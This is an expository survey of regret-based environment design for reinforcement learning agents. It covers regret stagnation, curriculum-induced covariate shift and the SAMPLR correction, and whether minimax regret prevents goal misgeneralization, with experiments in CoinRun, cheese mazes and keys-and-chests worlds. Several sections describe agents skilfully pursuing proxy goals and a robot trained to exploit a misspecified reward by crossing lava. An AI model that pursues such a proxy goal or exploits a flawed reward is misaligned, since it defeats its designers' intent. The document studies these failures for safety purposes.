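The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. When the student can see which one, it earns 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one, so its regret is at most 2. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10, and even the best guess has a regret of about 19.7. PLR therefore trained almost entirely on games with hidden answers. Both PLR and ReMiDi reached minimax regret, but when the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students always chose correctly, while PLR's chose more or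 less at random.

The researchers also tested four simulated robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk while the generator distorted its movements. In others, it had to guess a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the average return over ten runs for walking without distortion.

| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
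| Return-minimising PLR | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These results show that stagnation can occur and that ReMiDi can overcome it, but not that stagnation is common. Beukman and colleagues designed every test to contain unavoidable regret, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. They also suggest that the problem is less severe in practice because regret estimates are usually inaccurate.

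That second reason depends on how regret is estimated. With maximum Monte Carlo, a student that can't see the goal in a T-maze should predict a return of 0, and after one lucky success its best return is 1. The score is the difference between the two, so it stays at 1, while an ordinary maze the student has never solved scores about 0. This estimate would favour T-mazes even more strongly than true regret does.

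ReMiDi also has practical drawbacks. It has to approach an equilibrium several times, and the full definition could require as many rounds as there are levels. The maze experiments used only four buffers of 256 levels each, but by the last round ReMiDi still had to repeat each of the student's actions on 768 stored levels to compare observations. This comparison worked because the simulators were deterministic. If the environment included random events, a developer would have to include the random seed in the level or train a model to estimate whether an earlier level could have produced the same observations.

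### Learning the wrong odds

A student can also learn the wrong behaviour on levels that the generator chooses often. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have black ice, which is hard to see in advance. A generator that looks for difficult levels may choose icy roads far more often than they occur. The car then learns to expect ice and drives slowly in good weather.

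Suppose ice covers a bend on 10% of days, and the car has to choose its speed without knowing whether there is ice.

| Choice | Return if dry | Return if icy | Average, 10% ice | Average, 50% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Drive slowly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Driving fast has a regret of 0.5 on ice, and driving slowly has a regret of 0.5 on a dry road. The generator therefore chooses ice for a student that usually drives fast and a dry road for one that usually drives slowly. At equilibrium, the bend is icy half the time in training, and the student drives fast half the time. On real roads, this student has an average return of 0.7, while one that always drives fast averages 0.9. If driving slowly returned 0.6 and the generator still chose ice half the time, the student would learn to always drive slowly.

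The first student has made no mistake by the standard of minimax regret, because that standard doesn't take into account that ice is rare. But a developer who knows how often ice occurs would want the car to use that knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. (Obando-Ceron and colleagues use the similar term "curriculum-induced distribution shift" for a separate problem, in which a changing mix of levels makes training harder.) Covariate shift matters here only for aleatoric parameters, which stay uncertain however much experience the student has. If the car could see the ice, it would slow down on icy bends and speed up on dry ones, and the right choice on each would not depend on how often ice occurred in training.

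This argument assumes that training still includes every kind of level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximising generator may violate this assumption, because it can put all its probability on levels with unavoidable regret. Correcting the odds would then not help the student on levels it never sees.

### Correcting the odds with fictitious transitions

The simplest correction is to let the generator choose the shape of the road but draw the ice from its true distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It gives the student the correct probability of ice, but the student rarely practises on ice.

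The SAMPLR method lets the generator choose the ice as well and corrects what the student learns from each step. It trains the student on levels replayed from a PLR buffer as follows.

1. The student drives on the level the generator chose, which may have far too much ice.
2. At each step, SAMPLR uses the true distribution and everything the student has observed so far to calculate how likely ice is on the rest of the road.
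3. It copies the car's current physical state into a second simulator and redraws the ice there with these probabilities.
4. The second simulator calculates the reward and the next state that follow from the student's action. Jiang and colleagues call this a fictitious transition.
5. SAMPLR trains the student on the fictitious transition, while the original simulator continues with the generator's level.

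If $\tau$ is what the student has observed and done so far, $\theta'$ the hidden parameters and $\bar P$ their true distribution, the student learns to maximise

$$\bar U(\pi \mid \tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \bar P(\theta' \mid \tau)}\left[\bar U(\pi \mid \tau, \theta')\right].$$

In the earlier example, the generator can still make the bend icy half the time. But when the student chooses to drive fast, SAMPLR redraws whether the bend is icy, with a 10% chance of ice, so the student trains on an average reward of 0.9 and learns to drive fast. On a longer road, the student also skids more often than it would with naive grounding, so it gets more practice in handling skids.

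SAMPLR updates the odds correctly as the student gathers evidence. In the racing experiment, the proportion of icy track tiles varies from race to race and averages 1/16, or about 6%. After a student has driven over $N_+$ icy tiles and $N_-$ dry ones, the expected proportion on the rest of the track is

$$\frac{1 + N_+}{16 + N_+ + N_-}.$$

If 4 of the first 10 tiles are icy, this is 5/26, or about 19%. A driver who knew the true distribution would expect the same.

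Jiang and colleagues prove that the student's decisions are close to optimal under the true odds on every level, including rare ones, if SAMPLR reaches an approximate equilibrium. Ordinary training on the true distribution guarantees this only on average, so a student could do badly in rare situations without lowering its average performance much.

### Fruit and black ice

The first experiment tested whether a distorted curriculum leads to bad decisions. The student had to get through up to eight rooms by kicking down locked doors, then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70% of the time, for a reward of 3, and the banana was correct 30% of the time, for a reward of 10. The banana is the better choice because its average reward is 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple.

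PLR did worst of the methods tested. Its curriculum kept changing how often each fruit was correct, so the student never settled on the banana. Domain randomization used the right odds, but its students struggled with the rooms, and their average return levelled off at about 1. PLR with naive grounding increased the number of rooms gradually, and its students learned to choose the banana whenever they finished a level. SAMPLR is the same as naive grounding here, because the correct fruit affects only the final reward.

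The harm depended on how close the two choices were in value. The fruits would be equally good if the apple were correct 77% of the time, so at the true rate of 70%, a small distortion was enough to change the best choice. When the researchers lowered the true rate to 50% or 30%, PLR lost less.

The second experiment used a racing game with invisible ice on which the car could neither brake nor accelerate. The table gives the average return on Formula One tracks over ten runs. The first row shows results under the true distribution of ice, and the other rows show results with much more ice than usual.

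| Ice on the test track | Domain randomization | PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding in normal conditions and did much better with 40% or 60% ice. Training on extra ice therefore made the students more robust without making them too cautious.

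PLR gave students less ice than domain randomization did, the opposite of the failure in the self-driving example. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happened because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore greater potential regret. So a developer can't assume that a regret-based curriculum will at least err on the side of caution.

### What SAMPLR needs to know

SAMPLR requires the true distribution of the hidden parameters, which is easy to know for a game of dice but hard to know for black ice. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating it from data, and warn that a biased estimate will produce a biased policy. In the bend example, an estimate of 20% instead of 10% would do no harm, because driving fast is better whenever the probability of ice is below 50%. If the true probability were 45%, a similar overestimate would make the student choose the wrong speed.

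*DRED* (2024) also starts from the objection that developers rarely know the true distribution. Its method trains a level generator to imitate levels the developer already has, then chooses training levels from both the originals and the imitations according to the student's progress. This limits how far training can drift from the real distribution but, unlike SAMPLR, it doesn't correct the odds of a hidden event.

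SAMPLR also needs a simulator that it can set to any state. In the racing experiment, the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first and the calculated odds were exact, so the results don't show how well SAMPLR would work with a learned model. Training with SAMPLR took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods.

### When the problems affect a safety claim

Regret stagnation doesn't invalidate the claim that an agent's regret never exceeds a certain limit, but it matters when a developer uses this limit to argue that the agent is competent on ordinary levels. If no policy can keep its regret below 1 and failing an ordinary level gives a regret of 0.9, an agent could stay within the limit and still fail every ordinary level. If the unavoidable regret is 0.05, the developer's argument is much stronger. The developer therefore needs to know how large the unavoidable regret is compared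 with the regret from failures that matter. The same comparison affects the claim that minimax regret prevents goal misgeneralization, since *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* derives a weaker guarantee for agents that can't see the whole level.

Distorted odds matter for claims about average performance or accident rates in real use, but they don't affect a limit on regret for each level, which holds however often the level occurs. For a developer who wants a cautious car, a larger crash penalty in the reward is safer than distorted odds, which can also make the car act as if ice were less likely than it is. To check a finished car, a tester can draw the ice from its true distribution, or correct for oversampling with importance weights, and measure the average directly.

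A tester who searches for a finished agent's highest regret can run into stagnation too. The search could return hundreds of T-mazes in which no agent with the same view could do better, and miss failures in ordinary mazes. To avoid this, the tester can group levels that look the same to the agent and compare the agent with the best single policy for the whole group. With equal numbers of left and right T-mazes, that policy averages 0. An agent that turns at random also averages 0, so it has no regret against this policy and the search no longer returns the T-mazes.

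## Does minimax regret prevent goal misgeneralization?

An agent that fails on an unfamiliar level usually gets lost or stuck, but it can also travel skilfully to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed the second kind of failure experimentally and called it goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designer rewarded. They argue that this might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do damage that an incompetent one could cause only by accident.

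Minimax regret seems like a natural remedy for goal misgeneralization. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on levels where the two goals conflict, so a regret-maximising generator should produce those levels.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, one of the ProcGen games, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned anything. But in every training level, running right earned as much as looking for the coin, so training did not favor agents that looked for the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain how an AI system can learn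 the wrong lesson from its training.

"Run right" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that rewards nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels. It is hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall by letting it pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. Yet the part of its network that predicts future return gave its highest predictions just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be. The agent's actions and predictions therefore fitted two different proxies.

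They found the same kind of failure in three sets of mazes.

- A mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in simplified mazes of 5 by 5 tiles.
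- An agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

More varied training levels can help. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. The mouse needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a growing region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

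A developer who suspects an agent has learned a particular proxy goal can add levels where pursuing it doesn't achieve the intended goal. Proxies nobody has thought of are harder to address, and an automatic search for high-regret levels could be most useful for these.

### Levels that separate the two goals

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like an unoptimised policy, but earns low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't formally define "low". In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues instead measure how much return an agent can lose on each level by pursuing the proxy goal.

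Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy $\pi$ that is best for the proxy loses more than $C$ under the true goal:

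$$V^R(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, the level is usually distinguishing, because a mouse can go to the corner and stay there without getting the cheese. If walls seal off the cheese, every policy gets no reward and the mouse can't learn anything about its goal from the level.

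The definition of a distinguishing level requires only that some proxy-seeking policy does badly. If the mouse can reach the cheese but not the corner, all policies score zero on the proxy, so a mouse that avoids the cheese counts as pursuing the proxy perfectly. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse that tries to reach the corner might run into the cheese on the way.

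A fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the deployment levels are distinguishing. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is near zero and $\beta$ is near one, as when a developer trains a mouse almost entirely in mazes with cheese in the corner and then deploys it in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere.

### What the two theorems prove

Both theorems assume that the agent can see the whole level. They also allow for imperfect training by covering any policy whose result is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

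Theorem 1 concerns training for the highest average return, as in domain randomization, with returns between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and its average return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. In training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

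Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and pursuing the proxy loses more than $C = 0.8$ on each distinguishing level. The table compares a policy that loses 0.85 on those levels with one that pursues the true goal but always takes a slightly inefficient route.

| | Regret, ordinary levels | Regret, distinguishing levels | Average regret in training | Largest regret |
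|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the proxy | 0 | 0.85 | 0.0085 | 0.85 |
| Pursues the true goal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Either policy is acceptable when training for average return, and the one with the wrong goal scores slightly higher. If every deployment level is distinguishing, that policy loses 0.85 on average.

Theorem 2 concerns minimax regret. Because the agent sees the level, a single policy can behave optimally on each one, so the lowest achievable value of the largest regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has

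$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every level } \theta.$$

The policy that pursues the proxy fails the minimax regret criterion at a tolerance of 0.02, because its largest regret is 0.85. Any policy that meets the criterion has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, so its average return in deployment is within 0.02 of the best, whatever the mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return under every distribution over the level space must be within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret.

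The proof of Theorem 2 never uses the proxy, so the developer doesn't have to know what the proxy is. The theorem rules out every large loss, whether the agent has the wrong goal or gets lost, and it therefore assumes a lot about training. A tolerance of 0.02 on the average regret allows an agent to fail completely on 2% of levels, while the same tolerance on the largest regret doesn't allow it to fail completely on any level.

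If training leaves even one long maze unsolved, with a regret of 0.9, the tolerance must be at least 0.9. The guarantee then no longer rules out an agent that pursues the proxy on every distinguishing level with a regret of 0.85. This is a realistic concern, because PAIRED's agents failed most of their trials in two solvable test mazes.

Theorem 1 is also limited because it shows only that average-return training can accept a policy with the wrong goal. Whether training produces such a policy depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, and the theorem doesn't model this.

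### Hidden levels and imperfect generators

If the agent can't see the whole level, even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret. The guarantee then becomes

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon - g(\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the mixture of levels in deployment and $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average return over it. The comparison policies $\pi'$ have the same view as the agent. The gap $g(\Lambda)$ is the lowest achievable value of the largest regret over the whole level space, minus the lowest achievable average regret in deployment.

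Suppose the level space includes mazes where the cheese is behind one of two doors, and the mouse can't see which door and has time to open only one. The best it can do is choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. If every maze in deployment is fully visible and solvable, the gap is 0.5, and with a tolerance of 0.02 the mouse may fall 0.52 short of the best average return. It could therefore pursue a proxy that lowers its return by 0.5 on every level. If deployment consists only of the two-door mazes, with each door equally likely, the gap is zero, because no mouse with the same view could do better than chance.

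This is the regret stagnation that Beukman and colleagues describe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a staged refinement like Beukman's could address it.

The guarantee also weakens if the generator is imperfect. Suppose the student is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response to the generator's levels, and the generator is within $\delta$ of the highest regret it could cause. In a fully observable, finite environment, the student's average return in deployment is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$ below the best possible. If instead the generator responds to every possible policy with levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the maximum, and the student is within $\varepsilon$ of its best result against those responses, the gap is at most $\varepsilon + \eta$.

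These limits are useful when the generator makes small errors. But suppose it has found only mazes with cheese in the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret there, although it would have a regret of 0.85 elsewhere. Then $\delta$ is 0.85, and the guarantee allows nearly total failure. The developer would see only the low regret on the levels found so far and couldn't tell from it how large $\delta$ is.

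### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues based three grid worlds on the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. Each grid world is 13 by 13 tiles, and the mouse sees the whole maze, as the main theorems assume.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
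| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The labels are approximate. For example, randomly placed cheese sometimes lands in the corner or behind walls, and in Keys and Chests it can make sense to pick up several keys before going to a chest.

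The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, with runs at 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR, which stores and replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting position, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

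Each regret-based method ran with two estimates of regret. The sampled estimate is the highest return the student has ever achieved on a level minus its current average return there. The oracle estimate replaces the highest return achieved with the highest possible. Calculating the highest possible return in the two cheese worlds requires only the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, a program checks 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests.

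Agents trained with domain randomization learned the true goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With fewer, they evidently learned the necessary skills but the wrong goal. They still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

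Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. With a 1% share of distinguishing levels, robust PLR and ACCEL learned the true goal in Cheese in the Corner with either regret estimate. ACCEL with the oracle estimate learned it in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

Each training batch in the cheese worlds had 256 levels and 32,768 steps, so a run of 200 million steps used about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 10%, about 160,000 of them would be distinguishing levels. At the lowest share, ACCEL's random generator would produce only about 16 in a whole run. ACCEL could still fill its buffer with distinguishing levels, because its edits produced many variations of each one.

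Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as much computing time per step, but the longer domain randomization runs used more in total, so extra computation doesn't explain the regret-based methods' lead.

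The regret-based methods' advantage in Cheese on a Dish depends partly on how the researchers encoded the maze. They gave the mouse six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they encoded the dish only once, all the methods were fairly robust even at low shares. Adding copies made domain randomization much worse but hardly affected the regret-based methods. A developer can't treat 1% or 10% as a general threshold, because the share needed also depends on how noticeable the proxy is.

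Return-minimising versions of robust PLR and ACCEL produced agents that did badly even on ordinary levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. In most Cheese in the Corner runs, about 80% of the stored levels were impossible, compared with 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. The impossible mazes crowded out levels that would have exposed the proxy goal.

### Where regret-based training failed

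The regret-based methods also learned the wrong goal when distinguishing levels were too rare. Robust PLR was the least reliable method when it used the sampled estimate, and it can't replay a level that its generator has never produced. ACCEL makes better use of a rare level but still has to find one first.

When the original generator produced no distinguishing levels, standard ACCEL had none to copy. The researchers therefore tried a version whose last edit moved the cheese at random or changed the numbers of keys and chests. This version could create distinguishing levels from ordinary ones, and it prevented goal misgeneralization even when the generator supplied none.

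This success is easy to overstate, because a designer who thinks of moving the cheese could also have domain randomization move it. But an editor that can move any object would create these levels even if no one suspected that the corner mattered. The result is therefore a good reason to give the generator a wide range of edits, though it doesn't show that ACCEL can discover goal conflicts that its edits can't create.

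In another variant of ACCEL, each edited level had only the original small chance of being distinguishing. This variant did worse than standard ACCEL, which suggests that much of ACCEL's strength comes from keeping a rare level's useful feature while changing the rest.

The most serious failure occurred in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than domain randomization. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. Its best return so far is then well below the best possible return, which makes the estimated regret too low. For example, if the best possible return is 2.5, the agent currently averages 0.5, and its best return so far is 0.7, the estimated regret is 0.2 but the true regret is 2.0. ACCEL may then prefer an ordinary level where the agent once did well by luck. The researchers suggest that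 ACCEL's greater freedom worsened the problem by misdirecting its search more than robust PLR's.

With the oracle estimate, ACCEL succeeded in the same world, so the objective was not the problem. The oracle results show what better estimates could achieve, but the sampled results are more indicative of what the methods can do in practice.

The researchers took one saved agent from each training setup in Cheese in the Corner and tested it on 122 copies of a single maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Even some agents that did well on average missed the cheese in a few positions. A tester who tried only two or three positions could easily have overlooked these failures.

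These experiments are good evidence that regret can amplify a weak training signal against a proxy goal. They are much weaker evidence about partially observable environments or unknown proxies, since the researchers knew each proxy and built a generator to produce levels that expose it.

### Would learnability find the same levels?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test learnability, so any claim about its effect on goal misgeneralization is an inference from its formula, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The formula gives zero for any level the agent always fails. A mouse that always goes to the dish would fail almost every maze where the cheese is somewhere else. A generator that maximises learnability would therefore leave out the mazes that expose the wrong goal, while ranking by true regret would put them near the top.

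In practice, the mouse may reach the cheese by accident. The next table compares a distinguishing maze that it solves 5% of the time with an ordinary maze that it solves 50% of the time. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0.

| Maze | Success rate | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese away from the dish | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Difficult ordinary maze | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

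Learnability ranks the ordinary maze above the distinguishing one, while regret ranks them the other way round. As the mouse masters the ordinary mazes, their learnability falls towards zero, and the distinguishing maze could become the most learnable. Selecting mazes by learnability might therefore correct the mouse's goal late in training, provided that it still sometimes solves the distinguishing maze by accident.

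They are probably more common in Cheese in the Corner, where a mouse that reaches the corner can keep wandering until it runs out of time, than in Cheese on a Dish, where reaching the dish ends the episode. Learnability could also select distinguishing mazes early in training, before the mouse settles on the proxy, because an untrained mouse moves more or less at random and may find the cheese fairly often.

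The sampled regret estimate is also zero on levels the student has never solved. Yet robust PLR with this estimate learned the true goal in Cheese in the Corner with a 1% share of distinguishing mazes, so its students must have reached the cheese in some of those mazes. Learnability might have selected the same ones. The learnability formula therefore gives a clear reason to expect failure when the agent never succeeds, but not to expect learnability to do worse than sampled regret in every case.

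### How earlier training affects the goal

The theorems compare policies regardless of how training produced them, but an agent's history can affect which goal it learns. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies this with agents trained on one or two goals in sequence. Each goal was an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze of 8 by 8 tiles. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each with a different training sequence.

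They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including objects with colours and shapes the agent had never seen, and ran 100 episodes per pair. They used three quarters of the pairs to calculate a score for each object. These scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences even in situations their training had never covered.

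The agents often kept earlier preferences after learning a new goal. One trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

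In this experiment, shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiment favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. A developer therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will treat as the goal. This may depend on the network, the objects and how they appear in the image.

Brown and Young also built a simple model to predict these preferences from the training sequence. It treats the value of an object as a sum of the values of its features and simulates how training changes them. If all values start at zero and the agent trains fully on a goal with features $\phi$, the predicted value of another object $\phi'$ is proportional to

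$$\frac{\phi'^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi}{\phi^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi},$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how strongly the agent learns about each feature and how much it confuses one with another. With the fitted numbers, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross about 63% as much as a red one, and a red diamond about 29% as much.

The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared across 298 agents, and predicted preferences much better than chance. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, so order seems to account for little of the overall variation, though it clearly matters when two goals share a feature. The evidence comes from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run per sequence.

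None of these agents trained against a regret-maximising generator, but the results suggest how a leftover goal could survive such training. Suppose an agent has learned to seek blue diamonds and now trains to reach red crosses in mazes that contain no other objects. It can reach zero regret in all of these mazes and still prefer a blue diamond when it meets one later. A generator could expose this preference only if it could place a blue diamond in the same maze as the red cross. A model like Brown and Young's might help a developer predict such preferences and decide which objects to include.

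## What the guarantees assume about rewards and the range of levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explicitly assumes that the developer can train on distinguishing levels once the generator has identified them, so those levels must be in the level space. It also explicitly assumes that the reward on those levels favours the true goal. A stronger generator, a better estimate of regret or a longer training run can bring a student closer to the minimax regret policy, but none of these helps satisfy either assumption.

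### Situations outside the level space

The guarantee covers every level in the level space but doesn't limit regret anywhere else.

In a hypothetical level space, the cheese can be on any tile and walls can go anywhere, but cheese is the only yellow object. One policy takes the shortest route to the cheese, and another takes the shortest route to the nearest yellow object and stays there. In deployment, the agent encounters a maze that contains a yellow sponge and has a best achievable return of 0.9.

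| Policy | Regret in every available maze | Regret with the sponge nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the nearest yellow object | 0 | 0.9 |

The two policies act identically in every available maze, so no generator can find a level that distinguishes them. Which policy a student learns depends on what its network picks up most easily. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, agents learned to value the cross shape most readily and the colour black least readily. Agents that had trained on a wider range of features later pursued more kinds of object.

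*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a lemma that generalizes this problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If pursuing the second goal in some other environment gives very poor results by the standard of the first, a training method that accepts any fully capable agent may produce one that pursues the second goal there. The lemma does not show how likely this is.

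A developer who thinks of the sponge can add it to the level space. But Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that nobody can cover every situation this way, partly because some situations don't exist yet when the agent trains. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and later finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three.

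### Simulators and learned world models

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators, generative environment models and world models as ways to train on a very wide range of situations. A world model learns from recorded experience to predict what follows an action. Language models can widen the range further by writing environments as code.

A wider level space helps only if results in it match results in the world. Suppose the simulated return is within $\xi$ of the real one, both for the student and for the best real policy. Then

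$$\text{Regret}_{\text{real}}(\pi,\theta) \le \text{Regret}_{\text{sim}}(\pi,\theta) + 2\xi,$$

because the simulator may overrate the student by $\xi$ and underrate the best policy by $\xi$. With a simulated regret of 0.02 and an error of 0.05, the real regret is at most 0.12. But a developer can measure $\xi$ only in situations with real data, and the generator looks for rare ones.

Learned models are especially prone to this problem. They can reproduce effects that no programmer described, but they have the least data on unusual situations. For example, a world model that has rarely encountered hedges might wrongly predict that a robot can drive through one for a return of 0.9. The best route in reality goes around the hedge and returns 0.6. A robot that takes this route has no real regret, but its regret in the model is 0.3. A regret-maximising generator may therefore select this level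 and train the robot to drive into hedges.

A tester can catch the error by repeating the level outside the model, but can't do this for every level in a training run that uses millions of them.

### When the generator finds mistakes in the reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so she doesn't think to penalise lava. The table gives illustrative returns for a level where lava blocks the shortest route.

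| Route | Return, written reward | Return, intended reward | Regret, written reward | Regret, intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 0.8 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Around the lava | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

A robot that habitually follows dirt paths goes around the lava, as the designer would want. If its regret is below 0.02 on all ordinary levels, the generator will keep choosing lava levels until the robot learns to cross lava. Under domain randomization, with lava in one level out of 1,000, the detour would lower the average return by only 0.0003, so training would do little to change the robot's behaviour. Regret-based methods can correct a wrong goal because they amplify the few levels that reveal it, but the same amplification can teach wrong behaviour from a few badly rewarded levels.

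This danger grows as the student improves. Once the student has mastered the correctly rewarded levels, levels with a faulty reward make up a larger share of those that still show high regret. Designers usually write and check a reward with ordinary cases in mind, so its errors are probably most common in the unusual cases the generator searches for.

The theorem still holds here, but it guarantees good performance only by the written reward, even if that means crossing lava. A tester who uses the same reward also misses any robot that already crosses lava, because its measured regret is zero. Reading the high-regret levels is still worthwhile, since a person may notice that the robot acted correctly and the reward was misspecified.

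### Inferring what the designer meant

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose using the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment she had in mind. They call this inverse reward design. The reward for a route is $w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ counts features such as the number of tiles of each terrain, and the weights $w$ give each feature's value. If $w^*$ are the intended weights, the designer chooses the written weights $\tilde w$ in training environment $\tilde M$ with probability

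$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count when the robot follows $\tilde w$ in that environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. Since the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, the formula gives no information about the intended weight on lava.

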